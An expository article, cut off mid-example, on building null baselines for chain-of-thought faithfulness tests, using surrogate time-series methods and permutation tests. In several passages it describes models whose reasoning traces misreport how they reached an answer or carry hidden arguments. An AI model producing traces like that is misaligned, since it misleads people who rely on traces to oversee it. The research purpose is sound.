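# Null baselines for testing whether a reasoning trace drives a language model's answer

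## What a reasoning-trace test measures and why it needs a baseline

A language model is a program that continues text. It takes a sequence of tokens (words, parts of words, digits, punctuation marks), computes a probability for every token that could come next, picks one, appends it, and repeats. Models answer hard problems correctly more often if they first write out intermediate steps, so developers now prompt or train them to do that. The text between the question and the final answer is the reasoning trace, which many papers call the chain of thought.

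Some papers treat a model's reasoning trace as an account of how the model reached its answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 1,000 papers on chain of thought and estimated that 217 of them base a method or a safety argument on this assumption. In a faithfulness test of the assumption, a researcher alters the trace, asks the model for its answer again and checks whether the answer changes. How much change counts as evidence depends on the null baseline, the comparison condition that shows what result to expect if the suspected cause had no effect.

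Take a small problem. A shop sells 12 pens a day at 3 dollars each and pays 6 dollars a day in rent. What is its profit over 5 days? Suppose a model writes this trace:

```
12 x 3 = 36
36 - 6 = 30
30 x 5 = 150
The answer is 150
```

The last sentence, the answer line, states the result. The experimenter then asks for the final answer, and the model gives 150.

### Two routes to the answer

The causal diagram has three nodes: the question, the trace and the answer. One arrow runs from the question to the trace, since the model writes the trace in response to the question, and another runs from the trace to the answer. A third runs directly from the question to the answer, because the question is still in the context when the model answers. Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Correlation or Causation* that any token a model writes can depend on all the tokens before it. A model that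 is good at arithmetic could get 150 from the question without using the trace.

Fu and colleagues tested which arrows matter in a given task. They replaced the trace with a random one to test the arrow from trace to answer, and planted a hint naming a wrong answer in the question to test the direct arrow. They call the structure a causal chain if only the trace matters, a common cause if only the question matters, full connection if both matter, and isolation if neither does. In a common cause, the trace explains a conclusion that came from somewhere else. These labels should be read with care, because GPT-4 was classed as isolation on GSM8K, a set of school word problems much like the one about pens, though its answers obviously depended on the questions. The experiment showed only that one kind of hint and one kind of random trace made no significant difference.

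Agreement between trace and answer doesn't prove much either, since both routes lead to 150. In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) measured the gap between agreement and reliance on tasks where a fixed rule turns the intermediate text into a decision, so every edit has one correct consequence. In one task, the model wrote a step-by-step record of a short computer program's variables and then gave the program's output. The output of the largest model they tried matched its own record in 74% of cases, but the model both matched the original record and followed an edited one in only 16%. Across the tasks, the gap largely disappeared when the model could pass the intermediate text to an external tool that applied the rule, so some of the gap probably arises because the model has trouble with the calculation, not because it ignores the trace.

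### Three claims that share one word

Researchers who call a trace "faithful" may be making any of at least three claims. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites earlier work in which different measures of faithfulness gave different results on the same data.

The weakest claim is that the answer depends on the trace in some way, so removing or garbling the trace changes the answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) uses a measure of this kind, which counts a trace as faithful if replacing it with three dots changes the answer.

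Semantic dependence is a stronger claim. It holds if the answer changes because the content of the trace changes, as when replacing 30 with 28 in the trace changes the answer from 150 to 140. Surface dependence means that the answer changes because of the trace's length, format, vocabulary, fluency or position, regardless of content. Some definitions that sound demanding do not separate the two. *CASE* (2026) calls a process faithful if the question influences the answer only through the trace, and *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) likewise requires that no influence bypass the trace. These conditions rule out direct influence from the question, but neither alone guarantees that the trace affects the answer through the meaning a person would read in it. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) comes closer, because it compares the dependence shown by a model's behaviour with the dependence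 implied by the logic of the steps.

Another claim is that the trace reports accurately, meaning it correctly describes the computation behind the answer. Barez and colleagues require this and more. Their four requirements are that the steps matter to the conclusion, the conclusion depends on the reasoning, the trace discloses all the critical causes, and the reasoning is sound. They also describe a case of inaccurate reporting. Researchers traced the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59, and found that it combined something like a lookup table with a calculation of the sum. When asked how it got the result, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying digits.

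That finding required looking inside the model. Tests that only edit traces and observe answers provide evidence about bare dependence and semantic dependence, but they cannot establish accurate reporting. *SIFT* (2026) says accurate reporting "is not directly observable", and researchers have to approximate it, for instance by planting a decisive cue that the trace leaves out.

Dependence is neither necessary nor sufficient for accurate reporting. The blogger nostalgebraist (2024) gives a counterexample for each in *the case for cot unfaithfulness is overstated*. On an easy question, one internal computation might fix the answer and also produce a trace that describes that computation correctly. In the pens example, the trace would then be accurate, but the answer would stay at 150 even if someone edited or deleted the trace. In the other case, a trace could give one reason for an answer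 while its wording carries a hidden argument based on another, and the answer might follow from the hidden argument. Deleting that trace would change the answer, but a reader would have learned the wrong reason for it.

### Tokens as carried state

There is a more general reason to expect dependence without accurate reporting, and Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, set it out. A model carries nothing from one token to the next except the tokens. (Real systems store some intermediate results to save time, but they could recompute all of them from the text.) Write S(k) for the sequence after k steps and M for the model. Then

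S(k+1) = S(k) ⊕ M(S(k)),

where ⊕ means "append". Whatever an earlier step contributes to a later one has to pass through the sequence. On this view the trace is the stored state of a computation, like the contents of a computer's memory halfway through a job, and its resemblance to an explanation is a separate matter.

Their analogy is a person in a room with a problem on a whiteboard. The person's memory resets every ten seconds, and before each reset they can add one word to the board. They would write down intermediate results, leave out the mental work between them, and perhaps use private abbreviations. They couldn't solve the problem without the board, but an onlooker could still misread it.

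The same point applies to a program that computes the Catalan numbers, a sequence that turns up in counting problems. To reach 42, the program needs the earlier values 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, which it writes down as it goes. The list does not show the rule that generated it. A modified version could add 10 to every number it writes and subtract 10 from every number it reads. It would work just as well, but its list would be 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52, and someone who took those numbers at face value would misread them. Likewise, the "36" in the pens trace may be exactly the value required for the next line, but it does not reveal how the model multiplied 12 by 3.

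The shifted list shows that such an encoding is possible, but it is no evidence that language models use one. Levy and colleagues themselves raise the hypothesis that training on human language inclines models to use words in line with their ordinary meaning. The same bottleneck makes nostalgebraist optimistic, because if the information has to pass through readable text, reading the text is worth trying. The state view still complicates the word "meaning" in any test, since an edit that looks trivial to a reader might damage the state, and one that looks drastic might leave it usable.

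### Reading time and generation time

The chance of an answer a to a question q splits into two factors, as *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) sets out. In simplified notation, with z for a trace,

P(a | q) = Σ P(z | q) · P(a | q, z),

where the sum runs over all possible traces. The factor P(z | q) belongs to generation time, when the model is still writing. The factor P(a | q, z) belongs to reading time, when a finished trace is in the context and the model answers. Wang and Wei (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?*, work purely at reading time: they hold a finished trace fixed, disturb its text and measure what happens to the answer.

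A trace can affect the answer very differently while the model is writing it and when the model reads it back. To write "36 - 6 = 30", the model probably uses the 36 on the line above. Once the trace is complete, it could ignore every sum and copy the answer line. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, found this kind of difference in a small model with 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). He stopped the model partway through its own traces on 200 word problems and asked for the answer at once. Accuracy was 1.5% with the question alone, 2% after one step, 14% after two, 27% after three and 56% after the whole trace, so the answer was rarely available early. Yet when he gave the same model a finished trace with correct steps and a wrong answer line, it followed the wrong line in 63% of cases. A model ten times the size did so in 1%. For the small model,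 then, a reading-time test showing that the intermediate steps had no effect on the answer would be weak evidence about whether they had an effect while the model was writing them.

### The four tests of 2023

Much of this literature goes back to Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, who worked with a 175-billion-parameter model and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They introduced four perturbations:

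- Early answering cuts the trace off after some sentence and asks for the answer there.
- Adding mistakes replaces one sentence with an erroneous version, lets the model continue the trace from that point, and then asks.
- Paraphrasing rewords the opening part of the trace, again lets the model continue, and then asks.
- Filler puts a run of "..." tokens in place of the whole trace.

Each test was meant to rule out one way a trace can mislead. Early answering and adding mistakes test for reasoning that comes after the conclusion is already certain. Filler tests whether extra tokens help just by giving the model more computation, and paraphrasing tests whether the exact wording carries hidden information. Early answering and filler act at reading time, while the other two restart generation. This difference matters in the pens example. If the first line is changed to "12 x 3 = 38" and the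 model continues from there, it may well write 32, then 160, then "The answer is 160". If the same change is made in a finished trace, the answer line still reads 150.

Lanham and colleagues did not present the tests as conclusive. They had no separate access to the model's internal process, and they note that reasoning can affect the answer and still be unfaithful, or be faithful even if it was produced after the answer was already determined.

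### What a changed answer can mean

Suppose a researcher edits the pens trace to read "36 - 6 = 28", "28 x 5 = 140", "The answer is 140", and the model now answers 140. Semantic dependence on the subtraction would explain that, but so would copying from the answer line without attending to the subtraction. If the model instead answers 174, the result of subtracting the rent only once, the false equation may have caused the error in a way unrelated to the value 28. Many models also pick tokens partly at random, so a few answers would have changed on a second run with no edit.

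An answer that stays at 150 is no easier to interpret. The model may have worked from the question without using the trace, or it may have used the trace and corrected the false sum. In nostalgebraist's analogy, a machine takes over a person's voice, and they hear themselves say that everyone in France speaks Italian. The machine returns control just before they name the language spoken in Paris. Answering "French" contradicts what the machine made them say, but it hardly shows that their own reasoning is a sham.

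The usual summary of such an experiment is the flip rate, the share of questions on which the answer changes. The flip rate is subject to all these ambiguities, and it also depends on the strength of the edit. *Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength* (2026) therefore computes a separate flip rate for each edit strength, and compares edits to the trace with edits to the question only at equal strength.

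A flip rate can mislead without a baseline, as an experiment on exam questions shows. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the model changed its answer on 14.9% of them. When they instead paraphrased one sentence of each question and left the gender alone, the model changed its answer on 14.1%. The two rates were statistically indistinguishable, so the 14.9% rate alone doesn't show that the model is sensitive to gender. They argue that every edit is a compound treatment, because changing a variable in a text also changes words, and a model may react to the words. The same applies to edits of a reasoning trace. The method can still detect real effects. It found a clear gender bias on a different task, guessing occupations from short biographies.

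For traces, the corresponding step is to compare the flip rate after the edit of interest with the rate after a comparison edit. If a false step changed 20 answers in 100 and a harmless rewording changed 18, very little of the effect could be attributed to the step being false. Choosing the comparison edit is the hard part. Researchers can build a surrogate trace, an artificial one that keeps chosen properties of the original and randomizes the rest, but it is difficult to remove only the meaning of "36 - 6 = 30". Shuffling its symbols keeps the numbers but ruins the grammar. A trace from another question is fluent and correctly formatted but has the wrong numbers. A row of dots removes the meaning, the numbers, the grammar and the answer line, so the loss of any of them could explain a drop in accuracy.

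## Surrogate data: how time-series analysis builds null data sets

Physicists who study time series, which are measurements listed in time order, ran into a similar problem decades ago. They were looking for chaos, irregular behaviour produced by fixed rules rather than random disturbances. One sign of chaos is a low correlation dimension, roughly the number of variables needed to describe the system's state. But neighbouring measurements usually resemble each other, and this resemblance can produce a low estimate even in noise.

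Theiler, Eubank and colleagues (1992), in *Testing for nonlinearity in time series*, dealt with this by comparing the data with artificial data. Their method has four steps:

1. State a null hypothesis, a simpler process that might have produced the data.
2. Generate surrogate series that share chosen properties with the data and are otherwise random.
3. Compute the same test statistic, such as the correlation dimension, for the data and for every surrogate.
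4. Reject the null hypothesis if the value for the data lies outside the range that the surrogates produce.

They measured the difference as S = |Q − μ| / σ, where Q is the value for the data, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the surrogate values. Schreiber and Schmitz, in their review *Surrogate time series*, advise against this because it assumes that the surrogate values follow a bell curve, and the values of many such statistics don't. They recommend ranking the data's value among the surrogate values instead. With 19 surrogates there are 20 series in all, and if the null hypothesis is true and the series are exchangeable, each has the same chance of giving the smallest value. The data will then have the smallest value by chance one time in 20, which is the usual 5% limit on false rejections. A test that also counts unusually high values needs 39 surrogates at the same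 5% limit.

A simulation by Theiler and colleagues shows why the comparison is useful. They took an equation known to be chaotic, sampled its output far too finely and analysed it in a deliberately poor way. The estimated dimension levelled off at a low value, which a naive reader would have taken as evidence of chaos. But the surrogates levelled off at a low value too, so the plateau came from the resemblance between neighbouring points and was not evidence of chaos. When they sampled at wider intervals and left out pairs of points close together in time, the data differed from the surrogates by a huge margin.

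### Shuffling the values

The simplest null hypothesis is that the measurements are independent draws from one distribution. The researcher makes a surrogate by shuffling the data, which keeps every value but removes the original order. If neighbouring values are strongly correlated in the data but hardly correlated in 19 shuffles, the researcher can reject this hypothesis.

Shuffling tests whether the values in a series are independent of one another, which nobody believed of most series. Shuffling a year of daily temperatures puts January days next to August days, and the test then rejects the idea that today's temperature is unrelated to yesterday's. Theiler and colleagues therefore wanted a sequence of null hypotheses, each allowing more structure than the one before. *Dynamics, Complexity and Time Series Analysis* (2026) still presents three basic levels, which it numbers Algorithms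 0, 1 and 2, with shuffling as Algorithm 0.

### Randomizing the phases

On the next rung, the null hypothesis is a linear Gaussian process. Each value is a weighted sum of earlier values plus fresh noise from a bell curve:

x(n) = a₀ + a₁x(n−1) + a₂x(n−2) + … + noise.

The mean, variance and autocorrelations (correlations between values a given number of steps apart) describe such a process completely. A surrogate that keeps these and randomizes everything else therefore keeps all the structure the null hypothesis allows.

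The Fourier transform makes this possible. It rewrites a series as a sum of waves, each with an amplitude (its size) and a phase (where in its cycle it starts). The squared amplitudes make up the power spectrum, which carries the same information as the autocorrelations. For a series s(0), …, s(N−1) with its mean subtracted, the transform is

S(k) = (1/√N) Σₙ s(n) e^(i2πkn/N),

and the surrogate is

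s̄(n) = (1/√N) Σₖ e^(iα(k)) |S(k)| e^(−i2πkn/N).

Each α(k) is a random angle between 0 and 2π, except that the angles for k and N−k must be negatives of each other so that the result contains only real numbers.

Four points are enough to see the effect:

```
original:    4   3  -2  -5
surrogate:   6  -1  -4  -1
```

The original is the sum of a slow wave (3, 4, −3, −4) and a fast one (1, −1, 1, −1). Changing the slow wave's phase while keeping its amplitude at 5 turns it into 5, 0, −5, 0, and adding the fast wave back gives the surrogate. Each series sums to 0, and its squares sum to 54. If the first point is treated as following the last, the products of neighbours sum to −4 in both.

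The original falls in three steps and jumps back up in one, while the surrogate falls and rises in the same way. The sum of the cubed steps, including the step from the last point back to the first, is 576 for the original and 0 for the surrogate. Linear Gaussian processes are statistically the same forwards and backwards, so a measure of this asymmetry is a useful test statistic. With only four points, the difference could easily be due to chance, so a real test needs a long series and many surrogates.

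The Fourier transform treats the series as a loop in which the last point is followed by the first. If the two ends don't match, the loop contains a jump, and randomizing the phases spreads that jump over the whole surrogate as extra jitter. *Constrained randomization of time series data* (Schreiber, 1998) gives a 160-point example in which the correlation between neighbouring points dropped from 0.92 in the data to 0.85 in a surrogate. Such a surrogate is harder to predict than the data, so a test based on predictability can reject a true null hypothesis. The usual remedy is to trim the series until its ends match.

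### Allowing for a distorted measurement

The four-point surrogate contains a 6, although no value in the original exceeds 4. Phase-randomizing real data may produce impossible values, such as a negative time between two heartbeats.

The instrument may also distort what it measures. In their review, Schreiber and Schmitz cubed every value of a linear process, x(n) = 0.9x(n−1) + noise. The cubing alone caused bursts that might suggest groups of neurons firing together. The third null hypothesis therefore allows a linear Gaussian process to be observed through a fixed distortion, provided the distortion acts on each value separately and can be undone.

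Theiler and colleagues made surrogates for this case by amplitude adjustment:

1. Draw random numbers from a bell curve and arrange them in the rank order of the data, with the largest where the largest measurement is, and so on down.
2. Randomize the phases of this new series.
3. Rearrange the original measurements to follow the rank order of the result.

The surrogate is a shuffled copy of the data, so it has exactly the same values. Its power spectrum matches only approximately, and this mismatch causes a well-documented false rejection of the null hypothesis.

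Schreiber and Schmitz (1996), in *Improved surrogate data for nonlinearity tests*, simulated series of 2,048 points for which the null hypothesis was true by construction. They generated each series from the process x(n) = 0.95x(n−1) + noise, then distorted it by multiplying each value by the square root of its absolute value. For each series, they compared how well a nonlinear method could predict it and its 19 surrogates, and they repeated the test 300 times. A valid test would have rejected the null hypothesis in about 5% of the runs, but the test with amplitude-adjusted surrogates rejected it in 66%.

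The adjustment flattens the spectrum, moving power from the dominant frequencies to the others. This weakens the correlations and probably makes the surrogates harder to predict than the data. Anyone who trusted the test would have reported nonlinear dynamics in two thirds of these series, when the test had only detected a flaw in the surrogates.

The correction starts from a shuffle of the data and alternates between two steps. The first replaces the shuffled series' Fourier amplitudes with those of the data and keeps its phases. This restores the spectrum but changes the values. The second step therefore replaces each value with the original value of the same rank, which disturbs the spectrum again, though less than before. After about seven rounds, the rate of false rejections fell to the correct 5%.

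*Revisiting algorithms for generating surrogate time series* (2011) shows that adjusted and iterative surrogates often contain correlations between phases, which are a form of nonlinearity. A test that compares data with such surrogates can miss nonlinearity in the data. *The Spectrum Is Not Enough* (2026), a paper on forecasting, therefore uses plain phase-randomized surrogates as a cross-check on iterative ones.

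Kugiumtzis's *Test your surrogate data before you test for nonlinearity* shows how much the test's result depends on how the surrogates are made. As another safeguard, it suggests running the test first with a linear statistic, such as the correlation between neighbouring values. If the data and the surrogates differ on the linear statistic, a difference in the nonlinear statistic can't be trusted.

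### Searching for a suitable shuffle

All of these recipes depend on the Fourier transform, which limits the properties they can preserve. Schreiber's method instead searches for a permutation of the data that makes a cost function E small. The researcher defines E to measure how far a candidate surrogate is from having the required properties, for example as the largest difference between its autocorrelations and those of the data.

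The search begins with a random shuffle, then repeatedly swaps two values chosen at random. If a swap lowers E, the search keeps it. If a swap raises E by ΔE, the search keeps it with probability e^(−ΔE/T), where T is a "temperature" that falls slowly during the search. Accepting some bad swaps early on helps keep the search from getting stuck at a poor solution. The method is called simulated annealing, after the slow cooling of a heated solid.

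For a series of 1,000 points, the remaining error in the autocorrelations was 0.82 for plain shuffles, 0.08 for amplitude-adjusted surrogates and 0.03 for iterative ones. Annealing on a 1990s workstation reduced the error to 0.0055 in two minutes and 0.0003 in ten hours.

The greater benefit is being able to choose which properties the surrogates preserve. Schreiber used a recording of a sleeping person's breathing and heart rate to test how much of the pattern in the heart rate could be explained by its linear relation to breathing. He left the breathing record unchanged and made surrogate heart rates with the same autocorrelations as the original and the same correlations with breathing. The surrogates reproduced the cycles in the heart rate but not its asymmetry in time, so the asymmetry needs some other explanation.

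If a surrogate must preserve too many properties of the data, the only permutations left are the data and a few trivial variants, such as the data in reverse. Schreiber and Schmitz note that surrogates too similar to the data don't invalidate the test but may leave it with little power to detect anything.

### Typical and constrained realizations

A more obvious way to make artificial data is to fit a model to the real data and run it with new random numbers. Theiler and Prichard (1996), in *Constrained-Realization Monte-Carlo Method for Hypothesis Testing*, call the results typical realizations. They distinguish these from constrained realizations, which are surrogates that must match the real data on chosen sample properties.

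The distinction matters if the null hypothesis is composite, meaning that it covers a family of processes. For example, "the data come from some bell curve" is composite, and the unknown mean and variance are its nuisance parameters. Specifying a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 would narrow the hypothesis to one process.

Suppose a researcher tests for a bell curve using the average of x⁴, which depends on both the shape and the variance of the distribution. Typical realizations come from a bell curve with the estimated mean and variance, but the variance of each sample differs a little from the estimate. These differences make the average of x⁴ vary a lot between surrogates, which can hide a real difference in shape. In simulations by Theiler and Prichard, a test of this kind had a nominal false rejection rate of 5% but an actual rate of almost zero. It was also much worse at detecting data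 that did not come from a bell curve.

One solution is to use a pivotal statistic, whose distribution is the same for every process in the family. Here, dividing out the mean and variance makes the statistic pivotal, but this may be very hard to do for a statistic like correlation dimension. The alternative is to rescale every surrogate so that its mean and variance exactly match those of the data. With these constrained realizations, tests using the plain average of x⁴ falsely rejected the null at the intended 5% rate and worked about as well as tests using the pivotal statistic.

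The same distinction applies to two ways of resampling a list. Drawing values with replacement gives typical realizations, since some values come up twice and others not at all, while shuffling draws without replacement and gives constrained realizations.

Constrained realizations are useful only for hypothesis testing. Phase randomization in effect fits half as many parameters as there are data points, and Theiler and Prichard call it "a terrible, atrociously overfit, model" of the process. Its surrogates resemble the data too closely to show how much a statistic would vary if someone repeated the measurement, so the statistic's spread across surrogates should not be used as an error bar.

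### What a rejection rejects

The third null hypothesis combines four assumptions: the process is linear, its noise follows a bell curve, any distortion acts on one value at a time and can be undone, and the rules stay the same throughout the recording (stationarity). If the data fall outside the range of the surrogates, even flawless ones, any of these assumptions could be false, so the result does not by itself show that the favoured alternative, usually nonlinear dynamics, is true.

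Schreiber and Schmitz illustrated this with a linear process that they disturbed once with a large kick, which left one tall spike in the series. The surrogates had the same values and spectrum as the series, but contained many short spikes instead of one tall one. The test rejected the null hypothesis at the 99% level. The rejection was correct even though the process was linear throughout, because a process with a one-off kick is not stationary.

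In another of their examples, they distorted a linear process in a way that the null hypothesis allows and then subtracted from each value the value five steps earlier. This routine processing was enough to make the data fail the test, also at the 99% level.

The annual sunspot record gave Theiler and colleagues a less clear result. They could confidently reject a plain linear Gaussian process, but the evidence weakened when the null hypothesis also allowed for a distorted measurement. The correlation dimension then showed no significant difference and the prediction error barely showed one, though a measure of asymmetry in time still did. Even that difference could have a mundane explanation. Sunspot numbers are roughly proportional to the square of a magnetic field, and the null hypothesis doesn't cover squaring, which discards the sign and so can't be undone.

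Guarín, Delgado and Orozco (2011), in *Band-phase-randomized Surrogates to assess nonlinearity in non-stationary time series*, conclude that, in general, a surrogate test can only show what the data are not. Failing to reject the null hypothesis also proves little. *Time-series-analysis-based detection of critical transitions in real-world non-autonomous systems* (2024) warns that accepting a null hypothesis does not make it correct. For example, Schreiber and Schmitz could not distinguish the 1,560 values of the Southern Oscillation Index, a monthly climate record, from 99 surrogates. They thought it more likely that one index captures too little of the climate to show its nonlinearity than that the climate is linear.

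If a known feature of the data would make the test reject the null for an uninteresting reason, the researcher can make the surrogates preserve that feature too. Returns on a German bond future, for instance, go through calm and turbulent periods. Schreiber and Schmitz made surrogates with the same periods, and a test for asymmetry in time then found no difference between the surrogates and the data.

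Guarín and colleagues handled non-stationary data by randomizing only the phases of the faster waves, which leaves slow changes in place. The test's accuracy depends on the cutoff between fast and slow. If too few phases are randomized, the surrogates are almost copies of the data and the test misses real nonlinearity. Randomizing too many brings back the false detections.

### What carries over to text

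The most useful habit to take from this work is to write down which properties a surrogate keeps. What follows is an argument from how the method works, not a published result. For a reasoning trace z with kept properties s(z), a null hypothesis might be

P(a | q, z) = P(a | q, z′) whenever s(z) = s(z′).

Under the null hypothesis, the model gives each answer a to the question q the same probability after any two traces with the same kept properties. This hypothesis is composite because it does not specify how the answer depends on length, vocabulary or format. That favours constrained surrogates, which match the original trace exactly on those properties.

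For the trace about the pens, a plain shuffle keeps only the list of tokens, so lower accuracy could have several causes, as it could with a row of dots. A stricter surrogate could keep the answer line and the layout of each equation, and shuffle only the remaining numbers. Lower accuracy would then rule out more of the trivial explanations, but it would still show only that something outside s(z) matters, which might not be the meaning.

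Phase randomization has no direct counterpart for text, because a Fourier transform needs quantities that can be meaningfully added and averaged, and tokens are categories. The identification numbers a model gives its tokens are arbitrary, so renumbering the vocabulary would change the "spectrum" of a trace without changing any of its words. Amplitude adjustment and the iterative method fail for the same reason, and also because tokens have no natural rank order.

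Shuffling carries over to reasoning traces because it needs no arithmetic on the tokens. Annealing does too, because it only has to swap tokens and measure the mismatch with a chosen target, such as the original trace's counts of adjacent token pairs. But a trace as short as the one about the pens may have very few rearrangements that keep all those counts, and some of them may still contain most of the original calculation.

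## Permutation tests: when a shuffled comparison is valid

Ranking real data among surrogates gives the right error rate only if the data and the surrogates are exchangeable, meaning that rearranging them leaves their joint distribution unchanged when the null hypothesis is true. In a permutation test, the researcher tries to meet this condition by shuffling the real data to make the surrogates.

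The idea goes back to a tea-tasting experiment that the statistician Ronald Fisher described in 1935, and which Ritzwoller, Romano and Shaikh (2024) retell in *Randomization Inference*. A colleague claimed to be able to tell whether the tea or the milk had gone into the cup first. Fisher prepared eight cups, four of each kind, and presented them in random order. There are 70 ways to pick four cups out of eight, so someone who couldn't taste the difference would have one chance in 70 of getting every cup right. A perfect score therefore has a p-value of 1/70. (The p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the null hypothesis is true.)

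A permutation test is valid when the null hypothesis implies that every rearrangement in a suitable set leaves the distribution of the data unchanged. If the null is true, the real data's test statistic is equally likely to take any rank among the statistics of the rearranged data, so it lands in the top 5% at most 5% of the time. The test is exact, meaning that this limit holds at every sample size and for any statistic the researcher fixes in advance, without assuming a normal distribution. Schreiber and Schmitz warn that tuning the statistic to the real data makes the comparison with the surrogate data unfair.

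Comparing a statistic with zero can mislead if its average under the null hypothesis isn't zero. In a 1985 basketball study, researchers had players take 100 shots each, compared the success rate after a run of hits with the rate after a run of misses, and found no significant streaks. But in a short random sequence, this difference is below zero on average. Miller and Sanjurjo reanalysed the data in 2018 by shuffling each player's shots, which put the same bias into the baseline, and found evidence of streaks. Ritzwoller and colleagues add that all of this evidence came from one player.

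### Counting the original arrangement

Twenty questions and their traces allow about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ pairings, so researchers usually draw B rearrangements at random. If b of them score at least as high as the real data, the p-value is

p = (1 + b) / (1 + B).

The extra 1 in the numerator and denominator stands for the real data. Under the null hypothesis, the real data are one more arrangement, and they always count among those scoring at least as high as the observed score. The p-value therefore can't be less than 1/(1 + B).

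Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, found that many genomics programs computed the p-value as b/B, where b is how many of B random rearrangements match or beat the real data. This fraction is an unbiased estimate of the share among all possible rearrangements, but using it as a p-value ignores its uncertainty. Under a true null hypothesis, and without ties, b is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to B. With 20 rearrangements and a 5% limit, a researcher using b/B would reject the null if b were 0 or 1, which happens 2 times in 21, or 9.5% of the time.

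The mistake does more damage when there are many tests. Phipson and Smyth describe a study of 30,000 genes with 1,000 permutations each. Even if no gene had any effect, about 30 of the p-values would be exactly zero, and they would stay significant under any correction for multiple testing. Testing 30,000 separate reasoning steps this way would create the same problem.

If the random draws can repeat, the formula with the added ones is slightly too cautious, because the original arrangement may be among the draws.

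### Which sets of rearrangements are valid

Hemerik and Goeman (2014) show in *Exact testing with random permutations* that a test using only some of the possible rearrangements is valid if those rearrangements form a group. A group includes the rearrangement that changes nothing and the reverse of each of its members, and applying any two members in a row is equivalent to applying another member. Applying the whole group to any version of the data it produces therefore gives the same collection of versions as applying it to the original. This means the real version can't be identified from the collection alone, and under the null hypothesis all the versions are equally likely.

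Ramdas, Barber and colleagues (2022), in *Permutation tests using arbitrary permutation distributions*, give a small example of what goes wrong otherwise. Take four independent random numbers from the same bell curve, and let the statistic be the sum of the first two. The set has three members:

- leave the numbers alone;
- swap 1 with 3 and 2 with 4;
- swap 1 with 4 and 2 with 3.

Both swaps bring the same two numbers to the front, so they count one comparison twice. The original arrangement wins that comparison half the time and then gets a p-value of 1/3, but a valid p-value would be that small at most a third of the time. Adding the missing arrangement, which swaps 1 with 2 and 3 with 4, completes a group. When the original wins, the p-value is then 2/4, which is correct.

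When shuffling traces, it is a mistake to require that every question receive another question's trace. Leaving out the original pairing makes a p-value of zero possible, and adding it back only partly solves the problem. For four questions, nine arrangements leave no trace in its own place. Adding the original makes ten, and ten arrangements can't form a group because the group's size would have to divide 24, the number of all arrangements. Several of the nine give the same trace to the same question, but none shares a pairing with the original. So if the null hypothesis is true and the scores for different pairings are independent, the original scores highest more than one time in ten.

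The simplest remedy is to allow all 24 arrangements, including those that leave some traces in place. Another is to pass every trace along by zero, one, two or three places, since these four shifts form a group. For sets that are not groups, Ramdas and colleagues give a correction that first draws one member of the set at random and applies its reverse to the data, which hides which version was the original, and then applies the members of the set to the result.

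*Another look at the Lady Tasting Tea and differences between permutation tests* (2019) distinguishes permutation tests from tests like Fisher's, which are valid because the experimenter randomly assigned the order of the cups. Fisher's test doesn't need the rearrangements to form a group in the mathematical sense, but a permutation test does. Nobody assigns the original traces to questions at random, since the model writes each one for its own question. A test that rearranges them must therefore rely on an invariance that follows from the null hypothesis.

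### A null hypothesis for traces

The null hypothesis suggested earlier for a trace z with kept properties s(z) has a more compact form:

P(a | q, z) = P(a | q, s(z)).

A trace is a valid surrogate for z if it has the same value of s. Filler, shuffles and traces from other questions differ mainly in the choice of s. This approach has a precedent in Schreiber and Schmitz, who note that for all but the simplest null hypotheses, one usually can't name the class of processes being tested, only the properties that the surrogates must share with the data.

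The equation is about what happens when the model reads a trace, so researchers can test it with stored traces. *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* (2026) describes such a set-up. The model writes each trace once, and the experimenters supply it again at a separate answer stage after changing the evidence in the context or editing the trace.

To see why the test statistic is invariant, take n questions and their n traces, and suppose for now that all the traces have the same kept properties. Give the model question i with trace j, sample one answer, and let X(i, j) be 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Under the null hypothesis, for any two traces j and k,

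P(a | qᵢ, zⱼ) = P(a | qᵢ, s(zⱼ)) = P(a | qᵢ, s(zₖ)) = P(a | qᵢ, zₖ).

All the scores in row i therefore come from the same distribution, and they are independent because the model samples each answer separately. Rearranging the columns of the table leaves its joint distribution unchanged. For a pairing π, which gives question i the trace π(i), the test statistic is

T(π) = X(1, π(1)) + … + X(n, π(n)).

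Under the null hypothesis, if all the traces have the same kept properties, the original pairing is no more likely than any other to have the highest total. If the traces differ in these properties, the valid rearrangements are those that give each question a trace with the same kept properties as its original, so that s(z_π(i)) = s(zᵢ) for every i. These rearrangements form a group, since reversing one or combining two still meets this condition.

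Log-probabilities are a more sensitive score than right or wrong answers, but they change what the p-value means. They involve no sampling, so under this null hypothesis all entries in a row would be equal, every pairing would tie, and the p-value would be 1. A single difference larger than rounding error would refute the hypothesis without any test.

A permutation test on log-probabilities can test a weaker hypothesis, that the columns are exchangeable over the sampling of questions and traces. Under this hypothesis, a trace's wording may affect the answer, but a trace has no systematic advantage on its own question over the others. A trace that raises or lowers the log-probability equally for every question adds the same amount to every total, because each full pairing of traces with questions uses each trace once.

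### Four questions and 24 pairings

In this invented example, each entry is the natural logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct answer. Question 1 is the problem about the pens, whose correct answer is 150.

| | Trace 1 | Trace 2 | Trace 3 | Trace 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | −0.2 | −2.0 | −3.1 | −2.7 |
| Question 2 | −1.8 | −0.4 | −2.5 | −2.9 |
| Question 3 | −2.6 | −2.2 | −0.3 | −1.5 |
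| Question 4 | −0.6 | −0.7 | −0.6 | −0.5 |

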